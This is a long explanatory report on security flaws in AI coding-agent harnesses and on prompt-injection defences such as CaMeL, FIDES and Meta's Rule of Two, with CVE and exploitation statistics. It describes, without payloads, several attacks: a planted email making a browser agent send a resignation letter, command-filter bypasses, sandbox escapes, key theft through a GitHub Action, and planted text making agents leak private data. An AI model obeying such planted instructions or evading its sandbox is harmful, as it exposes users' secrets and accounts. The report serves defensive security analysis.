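The standard labels also group together flaws with different causes, which matters for patching. The three Claude Code flaws that Phoenix Security found carry the same label, operating-system command injection, as several of the command-filter bypasses. The Phoenix flaws came from passing uncleaned text to a shell, which developers know how to avoid. They can fix each place where it happens, or write one safe function for the whole program to use. The filter bypasses, however, came from trying to predict what the shell will do. If a study counts both as "command injection", its totals can't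 show whether patching will eventually eliminate these flaws.

### Which flaws could patching use up?

Claude Code's 29 CVEs can be sorted again, this time by whether fixing them one at a time would eventually be enough.

About seven of the flaws look like ordinary coding errors. In one, Claude Code decided whether a file was in the project folder by comparing only the beginning of its path, according to GitLab's copy of the advisory. In another, it made the same mistake with website addresses. Comparing the whole path or address fixes the problem permanently. The other five make up the table's "other" row. None of the seven had recurred by June 2026, though several had been published only a few weeks earlier. If harnesses had only flaws like these, Holley's argument would apply to them almost as well as to Firefox.

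Ten of the flaws follow from the design. Nine are the command-filter flaws, including one that GitLab (2025) attributes to an "overly broad allowlist". The tenth is the approved website in Meged's third round. Anthropic could remove that site from its list, but any other site that reveals something about the requests it receives could be used the same way. OpenClaw's command filter, which Suwansathit and colleagues studied, also belongs in this group.

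The remaining 12 are in between. Seven happened because Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust them, and five because it mishandled links, folders or settings files. Claude Code does only a limited number of things when it opens a project, so its developers could check them all, but each new feature that reads a project file could bring the same problem back. The record fits this pattern, with two CVEs about trust in each of three consecutive quarters and one in the next. A rule that nothing in the project takes effect until the user answers the trust prompt would be more reliable than checking each feature separately.

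That rule would have prevented seven of the 29 flaws. Running every command in a sandbox would have limited the damage from most of the nine command-filter flaws, as long as the sandbox also restricted network access. Together, these two design changes could have prevented or limited the damage from up to 16 of the 29. The sandbox would still need its own patches, since three of the other 13 flaws were escapes from Claude Code's existing sandbox.

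## Whether redesigned agents remove the flaws, and at what cost

Neither a stricter trust prompt nor a sandbox around every command would stop an outsider's text from deceiving the model. Some researchers try to prevent the deception by training models and filters to recognise hostile text. Others redesign the agent so that the text it reads can't determine its actions.

### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

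In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that prompt injection has no fix like the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token. A developer can add an instruction to treat a web page only as data, but that instruction is just more text, and something on the page may outweigh it. Current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data.

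David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its access for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

OpenAI said much the same two weeks later about the agent in its web browser, Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams that target people. In one of the company's tests, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

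These judgements apply to current models, and a future kind of model might separate instructions from data. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to promise a complete fix, so its admission carries some weight.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests had used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated searches. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. Their programs repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

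| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
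| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens text for attacks | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens text for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed every time |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers, which is a different problem from prompt injection. The attackers also had advantages that real attackers might lack, including plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, access to their confidence scores.

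Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested a weaker attacker, who learns only whether an attack worked and has six rounds to improve it. With an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the improved ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it let through only 4.6% of the improved attacks. Filters make attacks harder, but tests with fixed attacks overestimate how much.

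Even a low success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker can send the same text to many agents. If 10,000 agents read an email and 1% obey it, the attacker controls about 100 of them.

Retraining a filter after every failure is enumerative patching. MetaSecAlign cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks to 2% but gave almost no protection against new ones. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack. The command filters in the GuardFall survey had a similar weakness, but a shell follows published rules, whereas nobody can list all the sentences that will deceive a model.

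OpenAI does this kind of patching more systematically. It has trained an AI attacker to find prompt injections that work on Atlas, and retrains the agent to resist them. The attacker can rehearse each attack in a simulator and see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. Nasr and colleagues say that training against freshly optimised attacks has made image-recognition models more robust, though only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's method may therefore reduce the risk, but the company gives no success rates and expects attackers to keep adapting.

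### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, assumes that a model can be deceived. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two models and never showing untrusted text to the one that issues the instructions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a channel's messages and tell him that the meeting is at 3 pm.

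1. The privileged model reads the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a small program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the text "Meeting at 3pm".
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks it for Bob's address. It tags the answer with where it came from and who may read it.
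4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the recipient, the text and their tags, and either allows or denies the action.

Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the user's private files. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't call any tools, and the program has no step that forwards files, so the attack fails however well it is worded.

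A message that gives a false address for Bob is harder to stop. The program runs as planned and sends the notice to the attacker, unless a policy forbids sending to addresses from untrusted sources. But that policy would also block Bob's real address if it came from the same channel. The program could then finish the task only if the user confirmed the address or it came from a trusted address book.

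Nikolaou and colleagues' addition to CaMeL, CaMeLoT, can detect this conflict before the program runs. It turns the program into a finite set of states and checks rules such as

AG(message sent → recipient trusted)

AG means "at every step of every possible path". If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends a description of that path to the privileged model, which can then write a different program. The check allows for a loop running any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

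### Labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, lets the model plan one step at a time, as ordinary agents do. It gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other can list who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

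T ⊔ U = U  and  {Ann, Bob} ∩ {Ann, Carol} = {Ann}

For example, if only Ann and Bob are allowed to read a trusted report, and only Ann and Carol are allowed to read a stranger's untrusted email, then a summary of both is untrusted and only Ann is allowed to read it.

Once the planning model has read untrusted text, FIDES treats everything the model does next as untrusted and blocks risky actions such as sending money. To avoid this restriction, FIDES hides untrusted text behind a variable name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the text.

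Sometimes the agent's next step depends on the hidden text. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can have a separate model read the emails and answer only yes or no. This one-bit answer is too short to contain an instruction, but an attacker could still cause a false "yes" and put a bogus meeting in the calendar.

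Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without this yes-or-no feature on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when not under attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
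| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, but the average completion rate fell from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES. Adding the same checks to the ordinary agent cut its average to 42%, so hiding text behind variables recovered some of the loss. With o1, which reasons better, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

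The zero is less impressive than it looks because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance which types an attacker would use.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta proposed the Rule of Two, a guideline that doesn't require a new kind of agent. Unless a human supervises it, an agent should have at most two of these three powers in one session: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world.

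An email assistant normally has all three powers, since it reads strangers' messages, sees private ones and can send replies. Its maker could make it safer by letting it write drafts but not send them. A coding agent also tends to have all three, but taking one away is harder because the agent needs the project's code, often needs bug reports or web pages, and has the job of changing files.

The rule is easy to apply but crude, because an agent with no access to private data can still wreck a project if it reads a malicious web page and can edit files. The rule is only a guideline, so how much usefulness an agent loses depends on which power its maker gives up.

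### What the safer designs cost

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested it on 112 professional tasks that one agent divided among four others (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*). It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no data-flow policies, so they measured only the effect of committing to a plan in advance. Policies would block some further tasks.

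Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences, but it reduced task completion the most on four of their five models. Two other designs that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced it by at most 7 points and kept attack success at or below 11% in every task category. The same researchers helped develop ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The safer designs also use more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, for 17 tasks in which an agent operated a computer, the models cost $5.40 with CaMeL (about 32 cents a task) and $76.07 with FIDES (about $4.50 a task). The defended agents got up to five attempts at each task, so a single attempt would cost less.

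The benchmarks probably understate the loss for programmers. CaMeL fails mainly when a task turns out, partway through, to need a step that wasn't planned. Debugging is largely like this, because each step depends on the last error message. Many programming tasks also require the agent to follow instructions it finds in a project's files. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 41 defences couldn't handle such tasks, because they followed only the user's request.

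Those tasks are also the most exposed to attack. When a user told an undefended agent to do whatever a document said, Ma and colleagues' fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with at most 63.9% for more precise requests. A strict design protects such a user mainly by blocking part of what they asked for.

### Fixing a shared cause

Developers may be able to fix a cause that several attacks share without redesigning the whole agent. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on Claude Code and Codex, each running three models from other companies. They had AI agents explain why each attack on the harnesses should work before trying it. In repeated tests, 117 of these explanations held up, and the researchers sorted them into eight families.

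Seven of the families occurred in AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful requests. Mao and colleagues wrote one patch for each, aimed at the condition that made the attacks possible. For example, a patch could check that someone had authorised a privileged action, or examine what a series of harmless-looking steps would do together. When they replayed the attacks, success rates fell in all seven families, by an average of 36 percentage points. However, the rates for two families were still about 33 percentage points above the average of the other five. One of these families presented harmful requests as fiction, and the other used fake signs of trustworthiness.

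The patches reduced attacks that split harm across steps by 29 points more than attacks that used fiction. This may be because split attacks are easier to check for. A harness can examine the combined effect of several steps, but recognising that a story is a pretext requires judging what the user intends.

With all the patches applied, attacks still succeeded 36.67% of the time on Claude Code and 33.33% on Codex. That was 41 percentage points lower than before the patches and 14 points lower than with the best general filter Mao and colleagues tried, so fixing shared causes worked better than screening messages.

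A determined attacker could succeed more often than these tests indicate, because Mao and colleagues replayed attacks designed for the unpatched harnesses. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that attacks designed for the patches would work better. The attacker in these tests was also the user, so the results may not apply to prompt injection, where an outsider has to attack through material the agent reads.

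### What the redesigns leave open

A design like CaMeL can stop outside text from adding steps to a plan, but the interpreter that enforces this can have flaws. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't track every way one value can depend on another. If a program sets a value to "approved" only when an email says so, the interpreter may still treat the value as trusted, even though an outsider effectively chose it. Developers could fix this in one place.

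The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another wrote a summary and a third sent it to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. The second agent included its summary in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as a trusted order. An instruction planted in the database could therefore make the third agent email the applicants' details to an outsider.

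Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing requests and data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query does. In their tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the fix. On the professional tasks, the fix reduced completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

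In those tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 planted attacks without CaMeL, though the attacks were fixed and it might not resist adapted ones. Misleading data is harder to stop than planted instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant misleading data instead of commands. Ordinary prompt injections succeeded 0.2% of the time against an undefended agent, but misleading data succeeded 49.1% of the time. A filter that caught about a third of the ordinary injections caught none of the misleading data.

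An agent can also do harm with the permissions it needs for its job. If a user asks it to pay the bill in a file, it has to read the amount and the payee from that file, and an attacker may have changed them. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make FIDES's isolated model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could prevent this by refusing all untrusted content, but then the agent couldn't summarise email from strangers.

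Someone also has to write the policies and label the data. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, but one of them might have shared it more widely. A company with a fixed set of office tools could write its policies once, but a programmer who keeps adding tools would have to keep writing policies or rely on defaults that may not be suitable.

When a policy blocks an action, the harness can ask the user to approve it. Approval requests are useful for rare, important decisions, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent ones cause "confirmation fatigue", which can lead people to turn the requests off. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that let other browser extensions start some of its built-in tasks, including ones that read a user's email. Manifold Security, which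 found the flaw, rated its severity as high by default but critical if the user had chosen "Act without asking".

### Which designs are in use?

Agent makers' documents describe limits on what agents can do more often than they describe a separation between planning and reading. Bolin describes Codex as using the same model to plan and to read the output of each command, an arrangement CaMeL is designed to prevent. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes permission rules and an optional sandbox. Microsoft has published a FIDES tutorial, but that doesn't show that any Microsoft product uses the design.

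OpenAI says it protects Atlas with a retrained model, monitoring, and requests for confirmation before the agent makes a purchase or sends an email. It also recommends using a logged-out mode when a task doesn't need the user's accounts. Like the Rule of Two, this mode limits what a deceived agent can do, since the agent can't read an inbox it isn't logged in to.

### Planning for a deceived model

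The NCSC advises designers to assume that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, and to limit the damage they can then do. David C suggests that designers imagine giving the attacker direct access to every tool the agent has. If the result would be intolerable, they should take tools away or enforce limits outside the model. If the agent would then be useless, the task may not suit a language model.

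This approach has a large advantage over filters because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. A limit on which files an agent can read works equally well however persuasive the attacker's text is. The approach also makes ordinary patching more useful, because developers can fix flaws in a sandbox or a permission check as they do in other software.

David C also passes on the rule that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads a stranger's bug report could then look at public code and suggest a change, but it couldn't publish the change or see the project's secret keys. Claude Code's GitHub Action broke this rule by letting agents that read strangers' reports reach those keys. If it had followed the rule, Meged could still have deceived the model, but he couldn't have used it to steal the keys.

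## Does fixing more flaws lower the risk of attack?

Taking secret keys away from an agent reduces the harm it can do without fixing a single flaw. The reverse can also happen, and a maker can fix hundreds of flaws without making users much safer. Harm depends on how many flaws a program has, but also on whether attackers find them, whether users have installed the fixes, and what an attacker can reach after breaking in. A rough formula for the expected harm is

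H = Σ q<sub>i</sub> × e<sub>i</sub> × d<sub>i</sub>

For flaw i, q is the chance that attackers learn of it and build a working attack, e is the share of users still exposed when they do, and d is the damage the attack would do if every user were exposed. Fixing a flaw that no attacker would ever have used barely changes H. This is why Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to choose what to patch first based on evidence of attacks, the machine's exposure and its importance to the business, as well as severity scores.

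The formula adds up the damage from each flaw separately, but an attacker often needs only one. Suppose a program has 50 flaws and attackers have a 5% chance of finding each. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 92%. Halving the number of flaws lowers the chance only to 72%, and with 5 flaws left it is still 23%.

### How many flaws do attackers use?

VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software, counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this with another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. It also reports that, according to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of CVEs, and that this share is stable.

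If attackers kept using 1.4% of flaws while the total rose from 48,150 to 100,222, the number they used would have roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400.

Direct counts of exploited flaws show a smaller rise. In the first row below, the 2025 figure comes from VulnCheck and the 2026 figure from its half-year report, Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports the second row's figures from Google's threat analysts.

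| Who counted | What they counted | 2025 | 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the period | 884 in 12 months | 495 in 6 months | +12% |
| Google | Flaws disclosed and exploited in the period | 127 in 12 months | 141 in 8 months | +67% |

Google's count covers two more months, running into a summer when monthly disclosures passed 10,000, up from about 5,000 in January, which may explain part of the difference. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication during the first half of the year, about as many as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

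The exploited share hasn't been steady over a longer period, either. Garrity shows it falling from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, because CVEs grew much faster than attacks. Most of the extra flaws seem to be ones that attackers can't use, don't want to use or haven't used yet. Garrity warns that attacks often come months or years after a CVE is published, so the exploited count for 2026 will keep rising. The share is also a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks both numbers, doesn't calculate the share because more organisations can now issue CVEs, which adds CVEs but not attacks.

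It isn't clear that the 1.4% still held in November. Zero Day Clock's combined catalogues listed 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months of the year. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, attackers would have had to start exploiting about 300 new flaws a month, more than three times the earlier pace. The 1.4% may be the figure for the first half of the year, carried forward.

Flaws that AI finds are about as likely to be attacked as any others. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. But that is the share used after the flaws were reported. It could have been higher or lower if nobody had reported them, because a fix prevents some attacks and the publicity that comes with it can cause others.

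### Reported but not fixed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until a maintainer fixes it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use Claude models to search important software for flaws. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in May that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the backlog as of June, and Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows it as of November.

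| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Not known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

In about five months, maintainers received 3,491 new reports and fixed 532 flaws. At that pace they would need about three and a half years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found, but VulnCheck has questioned the ledger's accuracy. When Anthropic claimed 421 fixes, VulnCheck found 70 CVEs in one part of the ledger and 82 in another, and the entries didn't add up to 421. Anthropic says some maintainers release fixes without publishing advisories, which makes fixes hard to count.

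Some flaws in the backlog may not be real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that these may include false alarms. However, outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a review.

A flaw in the backlog is no more dangerous than it was before Anthropic found it, as long as the report stays private, but someone else could find it too. This risk affects harness makers because they rely on other people's software. For example, Anthropic has disclosed a serious memory error in Firecracker, which runs the virtual machines in some agent sandboxes. Even after a flaw is fixed, users may wait a long time to get the fix. For instance, e2b's copy of Firecracker was a year old.

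### Attacks built from patches

Attackers have always been able to find a flaw by comparing the code before and after a published fix, then attack people who haven't updated. This used to take skill and speed. In October 2026 Mozilla disclosed signs that an AI model anyone can download could do some of this work.

Antipov cites as evidence a post by Holley, which describes signs that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit some Firefox flaws by using their fixes. More powerful models had found those flaws. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months at this kind of task. Defenders with early access to the best models should therefore have about half a year to find flaws before most attackers can. But each time they publish a fix that users haven't yet installed, they lose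 that lead for the flaw it fixes.

For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, gave GLM 5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped. The AI built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's web page in one of those versions. Building each attack took between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. The team had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early tests, so a beginner couldn't have done the same for $1,000.

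Attacks on the most recent versions needed both the fixes and a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the team spent about as much on them. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a better model or better instructions might have succeeded.

Mozilla has released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same part of 2025, so attackers have about seven times as many clues. Antipov writes that Mozilla now releases updates weekly and withholds the tests that accompany a fix to make these clues less useful, because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw. Braun and Kerschbaumer add that Mozilla keeps its bug reports private until most users have updated.

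Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. If only one layer at a time has public fixes that users haven't installed yet, an attacker who has to get through two layers must still find a flaw in the other layer without help from a published fix. Mozilla hasn't said when this will start. Holley doesn't want it to slow down fixes, and browsers need several days of testing before each release anyway.

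### The race between attackers and users

When attackers exploit a flaw, they usually start within days of its disclosure. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports a similar share, with attackers using 63% of 332 exploited flaws within a week of publication. They used 36% within a day and 85% within 30 days.

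The median time organisations took to patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which Tenable (2026) summarises. In 31% of the breaches, attackers first got in through a software flaw.

VulnCheck's figures are less alarming, with a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that attackers have used it. Its count includes old flaws that attackers first use years after publication, which lengthens the median. But the median has fallen from 120 days in 2025, so the delay is getting shorter on this measure too.

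In February, attackers exploited a flaw that an AI agent had found in a product from the software company BeyondTrust. Google saw one group using the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week. Google's analysts suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to look for new flaws.

Users of OpenEMR, a free program for managing medical records, had even less warning. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers began using five of the program's flaws within 24 hours of VulnCheck assigning their CVEs on 8 November. VulnCheck saw the attacks on decoy servers it had set up to watch for them. More than 100 OpenEMR flaws became public that month, but the decoys recorded attacks on only eight flaws, two of them from earlier in the year. Fixing those eight first would have protected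 a clinic far more than fixing any other eight.

### When publishing a fix helps

Rescorla's argument that publishing a fix can do more harm than good depends on four numbers. Let p be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw by themselves, and L the number of days they could then have used it. Let v be the chance that they build an attack from the published fix, and g the average number of days before a user installs it. Without the fix, each user can expect pL days of exposure to attack. With it, they can expect about vg days. Publishing therefore helps when

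pL > vg

The table shows the expected days of exposure when L is 500 days. The 43-day figure is Verizon's median, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Attackers | No fix | Fix, installed after 3 days | Fix, installed after 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (p = 2%, v = 50%) | 10 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Experts with AI (p = 10%, v = 100%) | 50 | 3 | 43 |

With only human attackers, publishing the fix more than doubles the exposure of users who take 43 days to install it. AI makes attackers more likely to use the fix to find the flaw, but also more likely to have found it anyway, so in this example publishing helps both slow and fast users. Fast users avoid 47 of their 50 days of exposure, while slow users gain very little. Users who never update are still worse off once the fix is published.

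The size of p depends on how often different people find the same flaw. Sometimes we know that attackers have already found it. For 23% of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck added in early 2026, it had evidence of attacks on or before the day the CVE came out. Fixing those flaws revealed little to attackers and protected everyone who installed the fix. Such a fix can prevent a great deal of harm even if thousands of other flaws remain. An incomplete fix increases the risk because it points attackers to a flaw that is still there.

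### Updates and access in an agent harness

A harness that updates itself can keep g down to a few days. Its maker can also release the fix first and disclose the flaw later. Amazon fixed Kiro's flaw 110 days before publishing the CVE, which gave automatic updates plenty of time to reach users. But anyone who updated by hand had no reason to hurry, and an attacker who compared the two versions could have found the flaw before the CVE came out.

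Fixes are harder to keep quiet in open-source harnesses such as DeepSeek's, because anyone can read a fix as soon as it enters the public code. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, so open-source projects need to patch and release faster. Closed code offers only some protection. Ament and colleagues note that AI is getting better at turning a finished program back into readable code, and that Anthropic has already used Mythos to study Windows patches this way.

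Automatic updates also protect only the software they replace. A harness may be a day old while the sandbox software under it is a year old. A company may also keep its automated systems on an old version to avoid unexpected changes.

Broad access raises d, the damage from each flaw that remains. If patching halves the number of flaws attackers can use, but users give their agents access to three times as much value, the expected harm rises by half. By contrast, a key that opens only one project and expires after an hour limits the damage from any harness flaw that could expose it, including flaws nobody has found.

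### Attacks on people who use agents

Attackers are already breaking into software for building and running AI agents. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, about 6% of all the exploited flaws it recorded, and saw attackers use ten of them against its own decoys. Attackers used two flaws to break into LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows. They then collected passwords and keys, probably including some for OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency miners, and tried to reach other machines. LangFlow servers are often reachable over the internet, so these attacks were much like those on any other web software.

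Criminals have also used coding agents against their owners. In August 2025 attackers slipped malicious code into Nx, a popular tool for building software. The code looked for installed agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and told them to search for files that might hold secrets. Patching the harnesses would not have stopped the attackers, who didn't need a harness flaw because their code was already running with the user's access.

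Most of the evidence about flaws in the coding harnesses themselves comes from researchers' demonstrations, including Meged's thefts of keys through Claude Code's GitHub Action, the command-filter bypasses in GuardFall, and the sandbox escapes that Cohen and colleagues found. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox were also demonstrations. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has used it on a real victim.

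The shortage of known victims is weak evidence that coding agents are safe. VulnCheck's decoy servers wait for attackers to contact them, but an attack on a coding agent can arrive in a bug report or a project file and run on a programmer's laptop. The resulting commands may look like the agent's normal work, so the victim may never notice. Attackers also have easier targets for now. A third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's half-year count were in content management systems, the software behind many websites.

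## How to tell from a project's record whether patching is converging

Known attacks on coding agents are still too few to show whether patching is making harnesses safer, so for now people have to judge from the flaws researchers report. The number of CVEs, the most obvious measure, depends on how hard people search and how a project counts, as well as on how many flaws the software has.

In *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, Walden (2020) studied how misleading the count was for the encryption library OpenSSL. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that let attackers read private keys and passwords. At the time, the project had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations. After Heartbleed, it received funding for four full-time developers and a code audit.

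| Period | Vulnerabilities reported | Per year | Average severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed (about 16 years) | 64 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| 2017 to 2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Walden concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is not a useful indicator of a project's security. OpenSSL's counts were lowest when almost nobody was looking after it, but the code was already flawed then. Only five of the 91 flaws reported from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed, so nearly all the others had been there during the quiet years. The four years before Heartbleed averaged 7.0 reported flaws a year, almost the same as 2017 to 2019, even though in between the developers had fixed those 91 flaws, begun testing the code much more thoroughly and started reviewing every change.

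The number of CVEs fixed per Linux kernel release has also risen with search effort, from about 500 to nearly 2,000 as people began searching with AI (TechSpot, 2026). Reporting rules also affect the count. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, people should report similar bugs separately if they affect different parts of the kernel, and a fix doesn't require a CVE. Whether a project bundles bugs into one entry can change the count even more, as when Mozilla began listing the bugs it found itself one by one.

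Four other measures are more informative, although each depends on assumptions that a project would have to check.

### New flaws per unit of search effort

Suppose a team spends $20,000 using AI to search a harness for flaws and finds 10, then spends $200,000 the next year and finds 20. The count has doubled, but the yield has fallen from 5 flaws per $10,000 to 1.

Ozment points out in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that the standard discovery curves assume time measures effort. Calendar time measures effort only if the analyst adjusts it for the number of people searching. Ozment suggests estimating that number by counting the people who posted to the main vulnerability mailing lists.

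His forecasts show how unreliable the unadjusted curves can be. People had found 39 flaws in OpenBSD 2.2 within 30 months, and two curves that fitted the data acceptably predicted totals of 43 and 50. Ozment and Schechter later counted 87 flaws in almost the same original code, using more sources and a longer period.

The effort spent looking for flaws is easier to record when an AI does the searching, because each run has a known model and price. Comparing runs over time is fair only if the model, the instructions, the parts of the program searched and the standard of proof stay the same, so a maker should keep running the old model after a better one appears.

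A falling yield doesn't prove that few flaws are left. Brady and colleagues argue that flaws vary widely in how easy they are to find. If so, the yield falls as total effort grows, even while many hard-to-find flaws remain.

### The age of each flaw when found

If a project is running out of old flaws, the flaws people find should have been in the code for less and less time. This had not yet happened in curl when Stenberg checked. The measure is reliable only if people search old and new code equally hard and correctly date when each flaw was introduced. Ozment warns that databases often list only the version that a reporter tested, which can be much newer than the version that introduced the flaw.

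Flaws can stay hidden for decades. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's harness to find several serious flaws in the Linux kernel.

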